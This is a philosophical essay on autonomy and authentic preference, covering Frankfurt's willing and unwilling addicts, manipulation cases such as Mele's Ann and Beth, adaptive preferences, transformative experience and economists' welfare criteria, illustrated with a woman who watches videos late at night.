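Frankfurt's 2005 definition has consequences that he does not spell out. In 1971 he held that the willing addict's will was not free, because the addict could not have had a different one. The 2005 definition does not mention alternatives, so the same man's will now seems to be free. The unwilling addict's will would also become free if he tired of the struggle and consented to his craving, but it is hard to believe that giving up frees him. The later definition also allows a will to be free without reflective endorsement, since the resigned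 addict accepts what he does without thinking well of it.

Other philosophers doubt that people are better off without inner conflict. Velleman discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love and treated the hatred as no part of himself. Velleman suspects that this made him ill, and that Frankfurt's remedy of rejecting a desire might do the same. According to Peeters, Frankfurt replies that repression hides a desire from the person who has it, whereas someone who rejects a desire can remain fully aware of it. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues from cases in which mixed feelings contribute to people's well-being. A woman who decides to emigrate without ever wanting to stay has not obviously chosen or lived better than one who is torn.

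### Policies, and people who live by their neuroses

Bratman bases a person's authority over her desires on her plans. He holds that she endorses a desire when she has a self-governing policy of treating it, or its object, as something that justifies action. Someone might instead adopt a policy of never counting her anger as a reason to send an email. She may still be furious, and may even press "send", but she has already decided how much weight to give the anger. Such policies give a person's life continuity over time, so they have a better claim to represent her than her mood at any one moment. Bratman doesn't count a desire as endorsed if the person satisfies it only to make it go away. A woman who drives to her holiday just to avoid the panic she feels on planes has accepted her fear, but she doesn't treat it as pointing to anything worth pursuing.

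Killmister thinks that Frankfurt, Bratman and Velleman all overlook people like the characters Woody Allen plays. These characters know their desires and anxieties are unjustified, but still treat them as reasons to live in a certain way. Suppose the woman who fears flying knows that planes are safer than cars, but also regards the fear as a deep part of who she is and would feel false to herself if she ignored it. She wants the fear to guide her and has a policy of letting it, which would make her fully autonomous on Frankfurt's and Bratman's theories, even though she acts on a feeling she thinks is wrong. If we judge by her alienation from the fear instead, she isn't autonomous at all, but this leaves out that she is doing what she thinks she has reason to do.

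Killmister's solution is to distinguish two forms of endorsement. A person can endorse a feeling as reasonable, which means only that it doesn't fall short of her own standards for such feelings. She can also endorse it as a reason for action. Each form adds to her autonomy, so the woman who won't fly is more autonomous than someone who endorses her fear in neither way but acts on it anyway. The distinction also separates two kinds of unwilling addict in Frankfurt's sense. One may find his drug perfectly desirable but think his health and his job matter far more. The other, a "doubly unwilling" addict, thinks even the desire makes no sense, and he is less autonomous than the first.

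Killmister accepts that a person loses some autonomy by having a feeling she considers unreasonable, even if she never acts on it. Her example is weeping at sentimental romantic comedies. She argues that governing oneself includes governing one's feelings, and that a person who can't bring them into line with her judgment has partly failed at it. The case for this is stronger with addiction, because a craving the addict thinks senseless can take over his deliberations, whereas a few unwanted tears at a film hardly affect a person's control over her life.

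### Should reflection have the last word?

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up among slave owners and believes he is robbing Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets out in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two armed men ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black, he finds he can't tell the truth and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

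If people govern themselves by acting on their considered judgement, Huck failed to govern himself, because he judged that he ought to give Jim up but lied to protect him. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), argues that he nevertheless deserves moral praise. During his days on the raft he had come to see Jim as a fellow human being, and he lied for that reason, although he could not have put it into words or defended it. His feelings responded to good reasons that he had missed when he reflected.

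A defender of Frankfurt or Watson can agree that Huck deserves praise and still say that he acted well without governing himself. She might also question how settled his judgement was. Twain has Huck admit that he would have felt just as bad if he had handed Jim over, which suggests that he wasn't wholeheartedly committed to the law. But neither reply restores the assumption that reflection is a person's better guide, because Huck's reflection guided him badly when he reasoned from his town's principles.

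The experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe suspects that examples about addicts have misled philosophers here. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024), he describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. People tend to say that the craving is not part of her true self. In a reversed story, Sandra feels a deep aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it to fit in with friends who use the drug. People tend to count the aversion as part of her true self, even though she rejects it. Knobe's explanation is that people generally tend to believe that a person's true self draws them towards what is good. To remove that influence, he imagines Sandra torn between two university subjects, one that she can't stop reading about at night and one that she always concludes she ought to study. He reports that most people then associate her true self with the subject she can't stop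 reading about.

These responses show what people mean by a "true self", but Frankfurt was writing about freedom. Sandra may still lack something if she can never have the will she wants, whatever others think of her true self. However, Knobe's cases weaken one kind of support for Frankfurt's theory, because readers who agree that the unwilling addict's craving is alien to him may be agreeing only that heroin is bad.

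### Freedom as responsiveness to reasons

If Huck deserves credit because he responded to good reasons, perhaps freedom consists in the ability to respond to them. Susan Wolf argues in *Freedom Within Reason* (1990) that people are free and responsible if they can do the right thing for the right reasons. On her view, someone who is so kind that she couldn't walk past an injured child is no less free for that. But a person who can't see what is wrong with his conduct lacks freedom, even if he endorses it wholeheartedly.

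John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set a less demanding test in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask whether the process that produced an action is "moderately reasons-responsive". Such a process must allow the person to recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to others. In at least one possible situation, it must also lead her to act otherwise because she had sufficient reason to. Their theory is about responsibility, and it does not require her to approve of her motives or even think about them.

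The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one thought behind such views is that a person who does something badly enough isn't really doing it. Someone who cannot tell what she has reason to do may give herself orders without governing herself. Critics reply that this replaces autonomy with "orthonomy", or right rule. Killmister adds that it becomes difficult to say what is wrong with paternalism. If nobody can pursue a bad desire autonomously, then stopping someone from pursuing one doesn't override her autonomy, though it often seems to. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* argues against the critics that nobody can govern herself without some capacity to govern well. The objection is strongest against theories that require a person's desires to be good. Fischer and Ravizza avoid most of it, since someone may be able to respond to the reasons against smoking and smoke anyway.

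Neither of Frankfurt's two addicts, the willing and the unwilling, can resist the drug. If responsibility depends on control, it seems that both are responsible or neither is, but if it depends on whether an action expresses the person's self, only the willing addict is responsible. In *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, Sripada (2017) points out that few examples separate control from self-expression so cleanly, and gives a systematic defence of Frankfurt's verdicts on both addicts.

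Sripada had described this self a year earlier. McConnell explains in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?* that Sripada identifies it with what a person cares about for its own sake. People who care about something tend to think well of it, rejoice when it fares well, grieve when it fares badly, and would feel a loss if they stopped caring. The willing addict cares about getting high, while the unwilling addict doesn't, and his craving works against everything he does care about. Sripada's account does not require people to reflect on their motives or endorse them, and according to *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, neither does any other recent theory of this kind. Huck's case is therefore no problem for the account, because he plainly cares about Jim.

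McConnell objects that people who relapse while trying to recover often do care about being high. One user he quotes loves the drug and would still be taking it if he could do so successfully. Sripada's account would make such people responsible for their relapses, which McConnell finds hard to accept given how miserable many of them are. He suggests that responsibility comes in degrees and is lower when people act on a care that comes and goes or that conflicts with most of their others. *Craving and Control* (2023) keeps both tests, arguing that addicts lack responsibility when their craving is not integrated into them as persons and they also lack enough control over what they do. This fits the cases better than either test alone, because it lets us hold the willing addict responsible for a craving he has made his own and also blame a man who dislikes his craving but could easily have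 resisted it.

### The viewer at midnight

The woman meant to watch one short video and watched for two hours. Each theory gives a different answer about whether she did so freely, and the answers depend on facts that we can't learn from her regret.

| Theory | Her viewing is free, or her own, if | It is not if |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt (1971) | She wants the desire to watch to be the one that moves her | She wants the desire to sleep to win, or has no view |
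| Dworkin (1988) | She can reflect on the habit and try to change it | She has lost that capacity |
| Watson (1975) | She judges the videos worth the lost sleep | She values sleep more and her desire to watch keeps her from it |
| Bratman | She counts the fun of watching as a good reason to stay up | Her policy is to give it no weight after bedtime |
| Killmister | She finds the desire reasonable and treats it as a reason to watch | She does neither; if she does only one, it is partly her own |
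| Fischer and Ravizza (responsibility only) | She would have stopped for some good enough reason | No reason could have stopped her |

Under Frankfurt's test, whether she watched freely depends on her state of mind at the time. She may have been struggling to stop, happy to go on, or watching without thinking about which desire she wanted to act on. In any of these cases, she could later say "I wish I hadn't." The third is quite likely when a feed starts the next video by itself, and it is the case Frankfurt's theory handles worst. She would lack free will, like the wanton addict, and presumably escape responsibility too. But unlike an animal, she could have asked herself what she was doing, and her colleague might blame her the next morning partly for not asking.

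Watson and Bratman can appeal to what she thinks at other times. If she values sleep more than videos on most days, her enthusiasm at midnight may just be a desire that has influenced her judgement. But a resolution to watch only one video tonight is not yet a policy, because she might make it every evening without ever deciding how much weight the fun of watching should have in her life. And if Watson was right to concede that people can freely do what they enjoy but don't think best, she may have stayed up freely while valuing sleep more.

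Fischer and Ravizza's test depends on whether the process that actually kept her watching was responsive to reasons, not on whether she approves. She would surely have put the phone down if she had smelled smoke, but that is weak evidence because the smell might have interrupted a drowsy habit and made her think. Her response to a smaller reason, such as a message that tomorrow's shift starts an hour early, would be more informative. If messages like that have led her to go to sleep on other nights, she was probably responsive enough to be responsible for both evenings, even if she endorses neither.

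## Does an endorsement count if pressure or manipulation produced it?

Suppose somebody slips a man a drug that makes him crave more of it and also makes him glad to have the craving. An hour earlier, he would have been appalled at the thought of wanting it. Now he wants the drug, wants that desire to move him to act, and feels no conflict about either. He is in the same state of mind as Frankfurt's willing addict, but the drug caused his approval as well as his craving.

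If autonomy depends only on how a person's present attitudes fit together, this man governs himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on such theories, he need not have done anything to bring about his higher-order attitudes, and they may be irrational or ill-informed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a hypnotist has interfered with someone's second-order desires, and says we would hesitate to call the victim autonomous. Approval was supposed to separate a person's own motives from forces that merely act on him, but it can't do that if one of those forces produced it.

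Requiring more harmony among a person's attitudes would not rule out manipulation. Christman (1991) observes in *Autonomy and Personal History* that brainwashers could condition someone so severely that she would go on developing her life as they intended without further interference. All her desires might then fit one coherent plan.

According to Weimer's reading in *Beyond History* (2009), Frankfurt accepts that the man is autonomous. Frankfurt can still say that whoever slipped the man the drug seriously wronged him, but that wrong does not settle whether the man now endorses his desire. David Shoemaker instead tries to find something the manipulated person lacks now, and suggests that it is the ability to reflect critically on his implanted motives. Weimer replies that a manipulator could leave this ability intact but make the new values so central that the victim judges everything else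 by them and seldom judges the values themselves.

### Ann and Beth

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers in the same department. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of careful thought, that other things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he hires brainwashers who erase her competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now reflects on her new devotion to work and approves of it as heartily as Ann approves of her own. If Ann is autonomous in her working life and Beth is not, the difference must lie in how each acquired her values.

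On Christman's theory, whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire depends on how the desire developed. Mele (1993) quotes the theory's three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance is not explained by anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman's standard of rationality requires little more than having no obvious contradictions among one's beliefs and no circular preferences. Beth would have fought the brainwashers if she had known about them, so her zeal for work is not autonomous. The man with the drug would also have resisted, provided we imagine him reflecting before it takes effect, since afterwards he would be pleased to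 see his craving grow.

Christman deliberately set no limits on which processes could produce an autonomous desire. He argues that for any process that seems to destroy autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. But whether a person would have resisted the process may be the wrong question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who endorse a desire but not the way others forced it on them. A pianist whose parents locked her in with the piano every afternoon would have resisted, and may still resent it, yet she now has good reasons of her own to love music.

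Christman later changed the test. According to Weimer, a person now passes if she would not feel alienated from her desire when reflecting on it in light of its history. The pianist passes, but Beth may too, because she would be reflecting with the values the brainwashers gave her.

Mele's own account focuses on what the brainwashers did. He holds that a person does not authentically possess a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and, as a result, she is practically unable to shed it. Those capacities include assessing and revising her principles. The condition does not apply if she arranged the bypassing herself, or if other values she holds or used to hold would support the new one. The second exception does not cover Beth, because her old values opposed the new one.

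It is also not enough for a person to have acquired a desire autonomously. In another of Mele's examples, which Weimer discusses, an addiction specialist called Alice makes herself dependent on heroin to study the experience. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of her desire for heroin. She developed the desire autonomously, yet she no longer seems to govern it. Weimer adds a second volunteer who has the willpower to quit but never considers quitting, because the addiction occupies her whole mind.

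A value can be a person's own even if they are unable to change their mind about it. Martin Luther supposedly declared that he could do no other, and few people conclude that his convictions weren't his. Weimer therefore requires that people be able to recognise important new information and adjust to it. If Luther had been unable to take in reliable evidence that a translator had forged the passages he relied on, we might begin to doubt that he governed his convictions.

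### Unchosen causes

Ann did not choose the parents and teachers who helped form her values any more than Beth chose her new ones. Christman writes, "No person is self-made." Some philosophers conclude that no action is autonomous if causes outside the person fully determined it, and that stories about mind control merely illustrate what determinism would mean for everybody. The regress of higher-order desires raises a similar worry even without determinism, because the series must begin with something the person never approved.

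Frankfurt can answer that this is why origins should not matter. People have characters they did not make, but they can take a position on them. Christman's answer is less sweeping. He requires only that a person would not resist the influence, not that she chose it. Mele can add that most influences pass through a person's judgement. Someone who argues with Beth about the value of philosophy gives her something to accept or reject, whereas the brainwashers gave her nothing to consider.

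These replies are harder to apply to small children, who have little judgement to bypass. For them, what may matter is what their upbringing leaves them able to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone whose education deprived her of the ability to question her attitudes would in effect be governed by her "programmers". An ordinary upbringing instils values before a child can assess them, but it also teaches her to assess them later. Some families teach this much better than others, so the line between upbringing and indoctrination is unlikely to be sharp.

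### Sour grapes

Pressure can change what people want without anybody intending it. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used this story as a model for adaptive preferences, which people form or change because their options are narrow. The fox ends up content, and nobody has lied to him, but he probably wouldn't think the grapes were sour if he could reach them.

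Elster held that such preferences undermine autonomy. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), Colburn agrees but thinks Elster did not adequately explain why. He argues that they depend on covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them, so she has not decided on them for herself. The fox can hardly tell himself "I think they are sour because I couldn't reach them" and go on thinking that they are sour. Colburn contrasts this with character planning, in which someone trains herself to want what she can have. A runner with a ruined knee who takes up swimming and works at enjoying it knows why her tastes have changed. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Colburn goes further and proposes that preferences are authentic if and only if they have no covert explanation, and that only satisfying authentic preferences makes a life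 go better.

A reply, *Colburn on covert influences* (2011), argues that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. The 2015 proposal does look too strong. Someone may enjoy a tune partly because she heard it constantly as a baby, even if she doesn't know that she did, and hearing it presumably still does her some good. A covert influence seems more worrying if the person would reject it, or the preference it produced, once she found out.

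Feminist philosophers have asked whether any test of this kind is enough when a whole society pushes women towards the same preferences. Dworkin and Christman both defend neutral conditions, under which a person can autonomously want almost anything, including a life of obedience. Natalie Stoljar disagrees. She discusses women who took risks with contraception partly because they thought it improper for a woman to plan for sex. They had weighed their options and might satisfy every neutral condition, but Stoljar thinks a preference that rests on an oppressive norm like this is not autonomous. Paul Benson requires that a person regard herself as competent to make her own decisions, whatever she prefers. A wife whose husband has convinced her that she is going mad may wholly endorse doing what he tells her, but she doesn't meet Benson's condition because she no longer trusts her own judgement.

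The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if people lose their autonomy by freely choosing to live under someone else's authority, "autonomous" will describe only ways of life that a particular theorist approves of. A nun, for example, would have to prove that she really endorses her way of life, while a stockbroker would not. Benson's condition is less open to this objection, because a nun can live under authority and still think well of her own judgement.

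Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), still judges preferences by a standard of value, but she doesn't assume that people whose preferences fall short of it lack autonomy. She is concerned with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for it, and that would probably change in better ones. A woman who feeds her husband and sons before herself may be malnourished and still be making a shrewd bargain with the people she depends on. An aid worker can offer her better options without first deciding that she lacks autonomy. I find this the most persuasive of the three positions because it lets outsiders object to the woman's hunger and still take her account of it seriously.

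### What does later approval prove?

Many deaf adults say they are glad that nobody cured their deafness when they were babies. Elizabeth Barnes rejects the suggestion that they are like the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, also considers their preference entirely reasonable, but denies that it shows what parents of a deaf baby should do now.

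Harman starts with a drug much like the one at the beginning of this section. It would lead a person to make terrible choices, yet feel happy with them and glad to have taken the drug. Nobody would treat this future gladness as a reason to take it. Her harder cases are those in which the later approval is reasonable. A fourteen-year-old knows that if she has a baby now, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. That attitude will be reasonable even if she can see that her life would have gone much better had she waited, but it gives her no good reason to conceive at fourteen.

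To reach that conclusion, she would need something like the principle that she should now have any reasonable preference she expects to have later, provided she will be no worse placed to judge then. A parallel principle for beliefs is attractive because beliefs are meant to be true, and the truth stays the same. But which preferences are reasonable depends partly on whom we love, and that changes. At twenty the mother loves a particular child who didn't exist when she was fourteen. Likewise, the parents of a deaf adult love someone whom deafness helped to form, and a baby has not yet become that person. Harman also thinks parents should choose the cure, which is controversial, as she acknowledges, but the argument from later gladness fails whether or not she is right about that.

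The girl would also be glad if she waited and had a different child in her twenties. Harman thinks that having a baby at fourteen would still be unreasonable, even though the girl would be glad of either choice. Nor should people choose whatever will make them gladdest. A mother who can barely cope with four children may know that a fifth would make the whole family worse off. If she has the fifth, she will be passionately glad she did, but if she doesn't, she will be only mildly satisfied.

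Expecting to be glad of a choice is still some evidence that it is the better one. Harman can tell that she will be glad tomorrow if she works on her paper tonight instead of going to a film, and the likely explanation is that working is better. This evidence fails if the gladness will be unreasonable or rest on misleading information. It also fails if the gladness will come from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

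L. A. Paul studies choices that change the person who has to judge them. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what it is like in a way that nothing else could, and also changes their central preferences. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines a person with a single chance to become a vampire. All the person's friends have done it and say that it is fabulous, but that no human can understand what it is like. Paul thinks having a first child presents the same difficulty. A woman who loves her child-free life may have overwhelming evidence that motherhood would make her happier by the standards she would then hold. If she acts on it, she puts the preferences of a future self she can't imagine being above the ones she has now.

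Critics doubt that the future self is so hard to imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Harman's suggestion that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has at least some idea of parenthood. Paul replies that parenthood may then not be transformative for that person. But a woman who knew exactly how contented she would be as a mother would still have to decide whether to use her present standards or her future ones. The vampires' enthusiasm is also doubtful evidence. In the discussion after Paul's talk, the psychologist Molly Crockett pointed out that people come to prefer what they have chosen, so the friends might have been just as enthusiastic about staying human.

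The same difficulty affects public policy. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, examine the proposal that lawmakers should judge an intervention by whether it makes people better off in their own view. When an experience transforms people, they may be happy with either outcome, in which case the criterion gives no single answer. Paul and Sunstein think measures of welfare might provide an answer, but acknowledge serious doubts about whether the two resulting lives can be compared.

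### Learning where an approval came from

A practical test of an approval is whether the person still holds it after learning how it arose. In a version Robert Young proposed in 1980, a person is autonomous if, once she is aware of how her upbringing produced a desire, she can either identify with it or get free of it. She applies the test herself, so outsiders can't use it to dismiss her contentment merely because they dislike her way of life. They can tell her what they know about the causes of her contentment and see how she responds.

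The main weakness, as Christman saw, is that strong enough conditioning could also control how someone reacts to the news. Beth, for example, would probably thank the dean. It helps if a person can think about the influence while she is free of it. Some patients with Parkinson's disease have electrodes that stimulate the brain to control their movements, and a few have become more impulsive or developed tastes that they have only while the current is on. Others say that treatment lets them live as their true selves. Discussing psychiatric uses of the treatment in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) recommend that patients consider such changes both on and off stimulation and see what they embrace over time. The man with the drug could do the same if it ever wore off. Beth is never free of her conditioning, so her approval proves little even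 though it survives the news.

A person's approval can also weaken for a bad reason. The pianist may be so angry when she remembers the locked door that she wants nothing to do with music for a month. The test is whether she can still find something in music worth caring about when she sets aside both the pressure and her anger at it.

The woman who watched videos for two hours can examine her disapproval in the same way. Perhaps she is ashamed partly because she has read many contemptuous articles about short videos. If the shame fades once she notices this, but she still minds being exhausted at work, her objection to the lost sleep is more clearly her own than the shame was.

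## Which of a person's conflicting judgements should count as theirs?

People can examine what caused a judgement, find nothing wrong, and still disagree with it a few hours later. Nobody manipulates the woman with the phone, yet her judgement changes. At eight in the morning she is tired and resolves to watch only one video that night. At midnight she thinks the videos are worth the lost sleep, because these are the only hours of the day she has to herself. A year later she has forgotten the tiredness and is glad of those evenings, which got her through a lonely winter.

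Her judgement in the morning is calmer and takes the whole night into account, but that may not be enough reason to side with it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about self-command in the 1980s, described people as behaving as if two selves were competing for control, such as one who wants healthy lungs and one who loves tobacco. In one of his cases, a pregnant woman asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during the birth, even if she begs for it. If she does beg, the doctor has to choose which request to follow. She made the first request when she was calm and not in pain, but during labour she knows more about what she is being asked to bear.

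Tyler Cowen argued in 1991 that writers on self-control had been too quick to side with the planner, because spontaneity is part of a good life and a far-sighted self can be too controlling. Some people even plan to weaken their own restraint, for example by having a drink before a party so that they will dance. Cowen's argument doesn't show that the woman is right at midnight, only that her morning judgement needs more than calm and foresight to be the one that counts. Calling her midnight choice present bias, meaning that she gives extra weight to the immediate moment, isn't enough either, since one could equally say that in the morning she gives that moment too little weight.

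### Better-informed selves

One response is to ask what she would think if she were better placed to judge. John Harsanyi distinguished a person's actual preferences from her true ones, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. These are called idealised preferences. If the woman would choose sleep once she knew exactly how the lost sleep affects her, then on this view she truly prefers sleep, even if she thinks otherwise at midnight.

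In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at moments when they could affect her desire, while nobody praises or scolds her. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational if it would fade. The woman might picture the next day's exhaustion every time she reached for her phone. But a desire can survive because it is hard to change, even if the facts don't support it. The woman in Killmister's example who fears flying could recite accident statistics for years and stay afraid, and her aversion to flying would then count as rational.

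Peter Railton's 1986 version separates the fully informed person from the person whose good is in question. He imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill abroad and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. On Railton's view, what is good for a person is what his fully informed self would want him to want in his actual circumstances.

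This arrangement helps answer an objection that Thoma raises to idealised preferences. Someone who had all publicly available information might no longer want to read or learn, but we can't infer from this whether reading is worthwhile for her now, when she lacks that information. Railton's adviser has no use for books either, but can still want her to read them. Similarly, an adviser who could easily stop after one video might tell the woman to leave her phone in the kitchen, knowing that the woman never stops after one.

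David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single adviser could be informed about every life a person might lead. To compare these lives fairly, the adviser would have to know what it is like to live each one, and some lives feel as they do partly because the people living them have never known anything else. Someone who has already lived many worldly lives can't find out what it is like to grow up in a secluded religious community and take its customs for granted. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it isn't clear that she could then appreciate every life adequately from one frame of mind.

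Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. What people notice and care about in a set of facts depends on their character, so the adviser must have some character. If the adviser has the woman's present character, it may prevent the adviser from appreciating some of the lives. If learning everything has transformed that character, the adviser may be a stranger to her. She can then reasonably ask why a stranger's wishes should settle what is good for her.

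In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone should idealise at all. We trust a working watch over a broken one because there is a correct time, which the working watch is more likely to show. If there were likewise an independent fact about what is good for the woman, it would make sense to consult her when she was well informed. But on these theories, what is good for her is whatever she would want under ideal conditions, so there is no independent fact for her ideal wants to match. One reply is that people want to know what they are choosing. Lonnie wants to feel better, so he has his own reason to care what milk would do to him. This reply justifies correcting mistakes that stand in the way of something a person already wants, but it is much harder to use it to justify replacing the woman's judgement with that of someone who has experienced every possible life.

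*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) discusses Derek Parfit's reason for not counting every desire equally. Parfit imagines injecting you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, and giving you a lifetime's supply. The doses feel neither good nor bad. You would satisfy thousands of extra desires, but it is implausible that he has done you a favour. Parfit suggested giving priority to global preferences, which are about a part of one's life considered as a whole. This favours the woman's view of her evenings over her desire for the next video. However, she considers her evenings as a whole both at eight in the morning and a year later, and reaches opposite conclusions.

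Heathwood himself rejects idealising and counts people's actual desires, as long as they are genuinely attracted to what they want and not merely disposed to pursue it. He describes a smoker who spends a miserable month resisting cigarettes and then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. The man would have been better off smoking. Heathwood's explanation is that abstaining never attracted him, so he gained nothing from doing it. One could instead say that he would not have wanted to abstain if he had known he was about to die. Heathwood's test is less useful for the woman, who finds both the videos and a good night's sleep attractive.

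### Choices that never conflict

Economists have looked for a way to handle such conflicts without imagining a better version of the person. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, begin with all the situations in which someone might choose. Each situation consists of a set of options X and a condition d, such as the time of the choice or the way a shop displays its goods, which may affect the choice but is not itself a reason to think one option better. Write C(X, d) for what the person would be willing to choose. Then x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if

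y is not in C(X, d) for any admitted situation (X, d) in which both x and y are available.

Put simply, x is better for a person than y if she never chooses y when she could have x. Suppose the woman can watch one video, watch for two hours or stay up all night. In the morning she can commit to one of these for the coming night, and at midnight she chooses on the spot.

| Options available | Chosen at 8 a.m. | Chosen at midnight |
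|---|---|---|
| One video, two hours | One video | Two hours |
| One video, all night | One video | One video |
| Two hours, all night | Two hours | Two hours |
| All three | One video | Two hours |

She never stays up all night when she could do either of the other things, so both are better for her. The criterion does not rank one video against two hours, because she chooses each when the other is available. One video is best if we exclude her midnight choices, and two hours is best if we exclude her morning choices. So where her choices conflict, the ranking depends on which situations we exclude.

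Bernheim and Rangel argue against trying to remove the conflict by treating "two hours, chosen at midnight" and "two hours, chosen in the morning" as different options. They say this would make her choices useless to anyone deciding on her behalf. A planner who has to give her a red car or a green one can ask which she would pick, because a red car is the same car whoever picks it. But a planner can't give her "two hours, chosen by her at midnight", because the planner would be the one choosing.

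One advantage of the criterion over ordinary revealed preference is that it never ranks options in a circle. The diner who takes soup over salad, salad over a sandwich and a sandwich over soup must still choose something when all three are available. If he takes the soup, he has chosen it when he could have had a sandwich, so the sandwich is no longer unambiguously better than the soup and the circle is broken. Choosing either of the other dishes would also break it. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion that avoids overruling people's choices can settle more comparisons than theirs. Under their criterion, however, nothing a person chooses in an admitted situation can count as a mistake. If we admit all the woman's choices, no alternative counts as an improvement on either her two hours of viewing or her resolution to watch only one video.

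Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a situation if the person misunderstood her options because she failed to notice, remember or predict something correctly. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of traffic because they look the wrong way, which doesn't show that they want to be run over. Evidence other than choices can show that such a failure occurred. On this basis, Bernheim and Rangel disregard the choices that addicts make in the presence of drug cues, because they think the cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward.

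The woman's midnight choices may be defective in this way. If she believes each time that the next video will be the last, she repeatedly chooses four more minutes and never chooses two hours. But her morning choice may also rest on a mistake. If she expects to fall asleep after one video but would lie awake until 2 a.m., "one video and a good night's sleep" was never one of her options. And if she knows at midnight exactly how long she will watch and how tired she will be, there is no error to correct. Some people will say her morning judgement is a better guide because she is away from temptation, and others that she appreciates the pleasure properly only when it is in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel say her choices cannot settle this.

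Asking her which of her choices she would like to be bound by does not help either. She would have to answer in advance, and the dispute is about whether choices made in advance deserve more weight. We would need a reason to give her answer special authority, and asking her to choose again would only raise the same problem about the new choice. Frankfurt's account of second-order desires faced the same regress.

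Bernheim and Rangel also consider counting only choices in which someone settles a whole plan at a single moment. For a person spreading a fixed budget over time, the best plan is then always the one she would choose at the start. Later moments count for less because nobody can choose the past. Her choices in March can show how she would divide the money she has left, but not how she now wishes she had spent January's. The woman's gladness a year later also has no effect on this criterion, because she can't choose those evenings again.

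### An inner rational agent?

The dispute over excluding choices became a dispute about what people are like. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most of them would have been hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, whatever time of day the snack was due to arrive. Being hungry now is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but we can't tell from this whether the people who chose Mars bars made the mistake or the people who chose apples did.

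Many behavioural economists assume that one of these choices expresses a person's real preference and that psychological interference explains the other. They then try to work out what she would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this treats her as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. These economists describe the shell's faults in detail but do not explain how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

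To test the assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner. He is just like Joe, the diner who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, but he has perfect reasoning, perfect self-control and all the available information. Even so, there may be no correct way to weigh the health benefits of fruit against the pleasure of cake. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. He could adopt a fixed ranking for consistency, but it would be arbitrary and would not reveal anything about Joe. The example is also a problem for Harsanyi, since it shows that a person with every relevant fact and flawless logic might still have no settled preference.

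Daniel Hausman replied that we can say Joe prefers fruit without supposing that there is another agent inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, that is evidence of what matters most to him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *‘On the Econ within’* by filling in more of Joe's life. He also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too bound by their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror, but if he had arrived at the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking him which situation brings out his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on whether he is at the mirror or at the counter.

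Hausman's argument is stronger when the evidence is less evenly balanced than this. If Joe regretted the cake at the mirror, at his desk and even in the cafeteria queue, and never regretted the fruit, we would have good reason to think he cared more about his health. We would not need to assume he ranked everything else on the menu.

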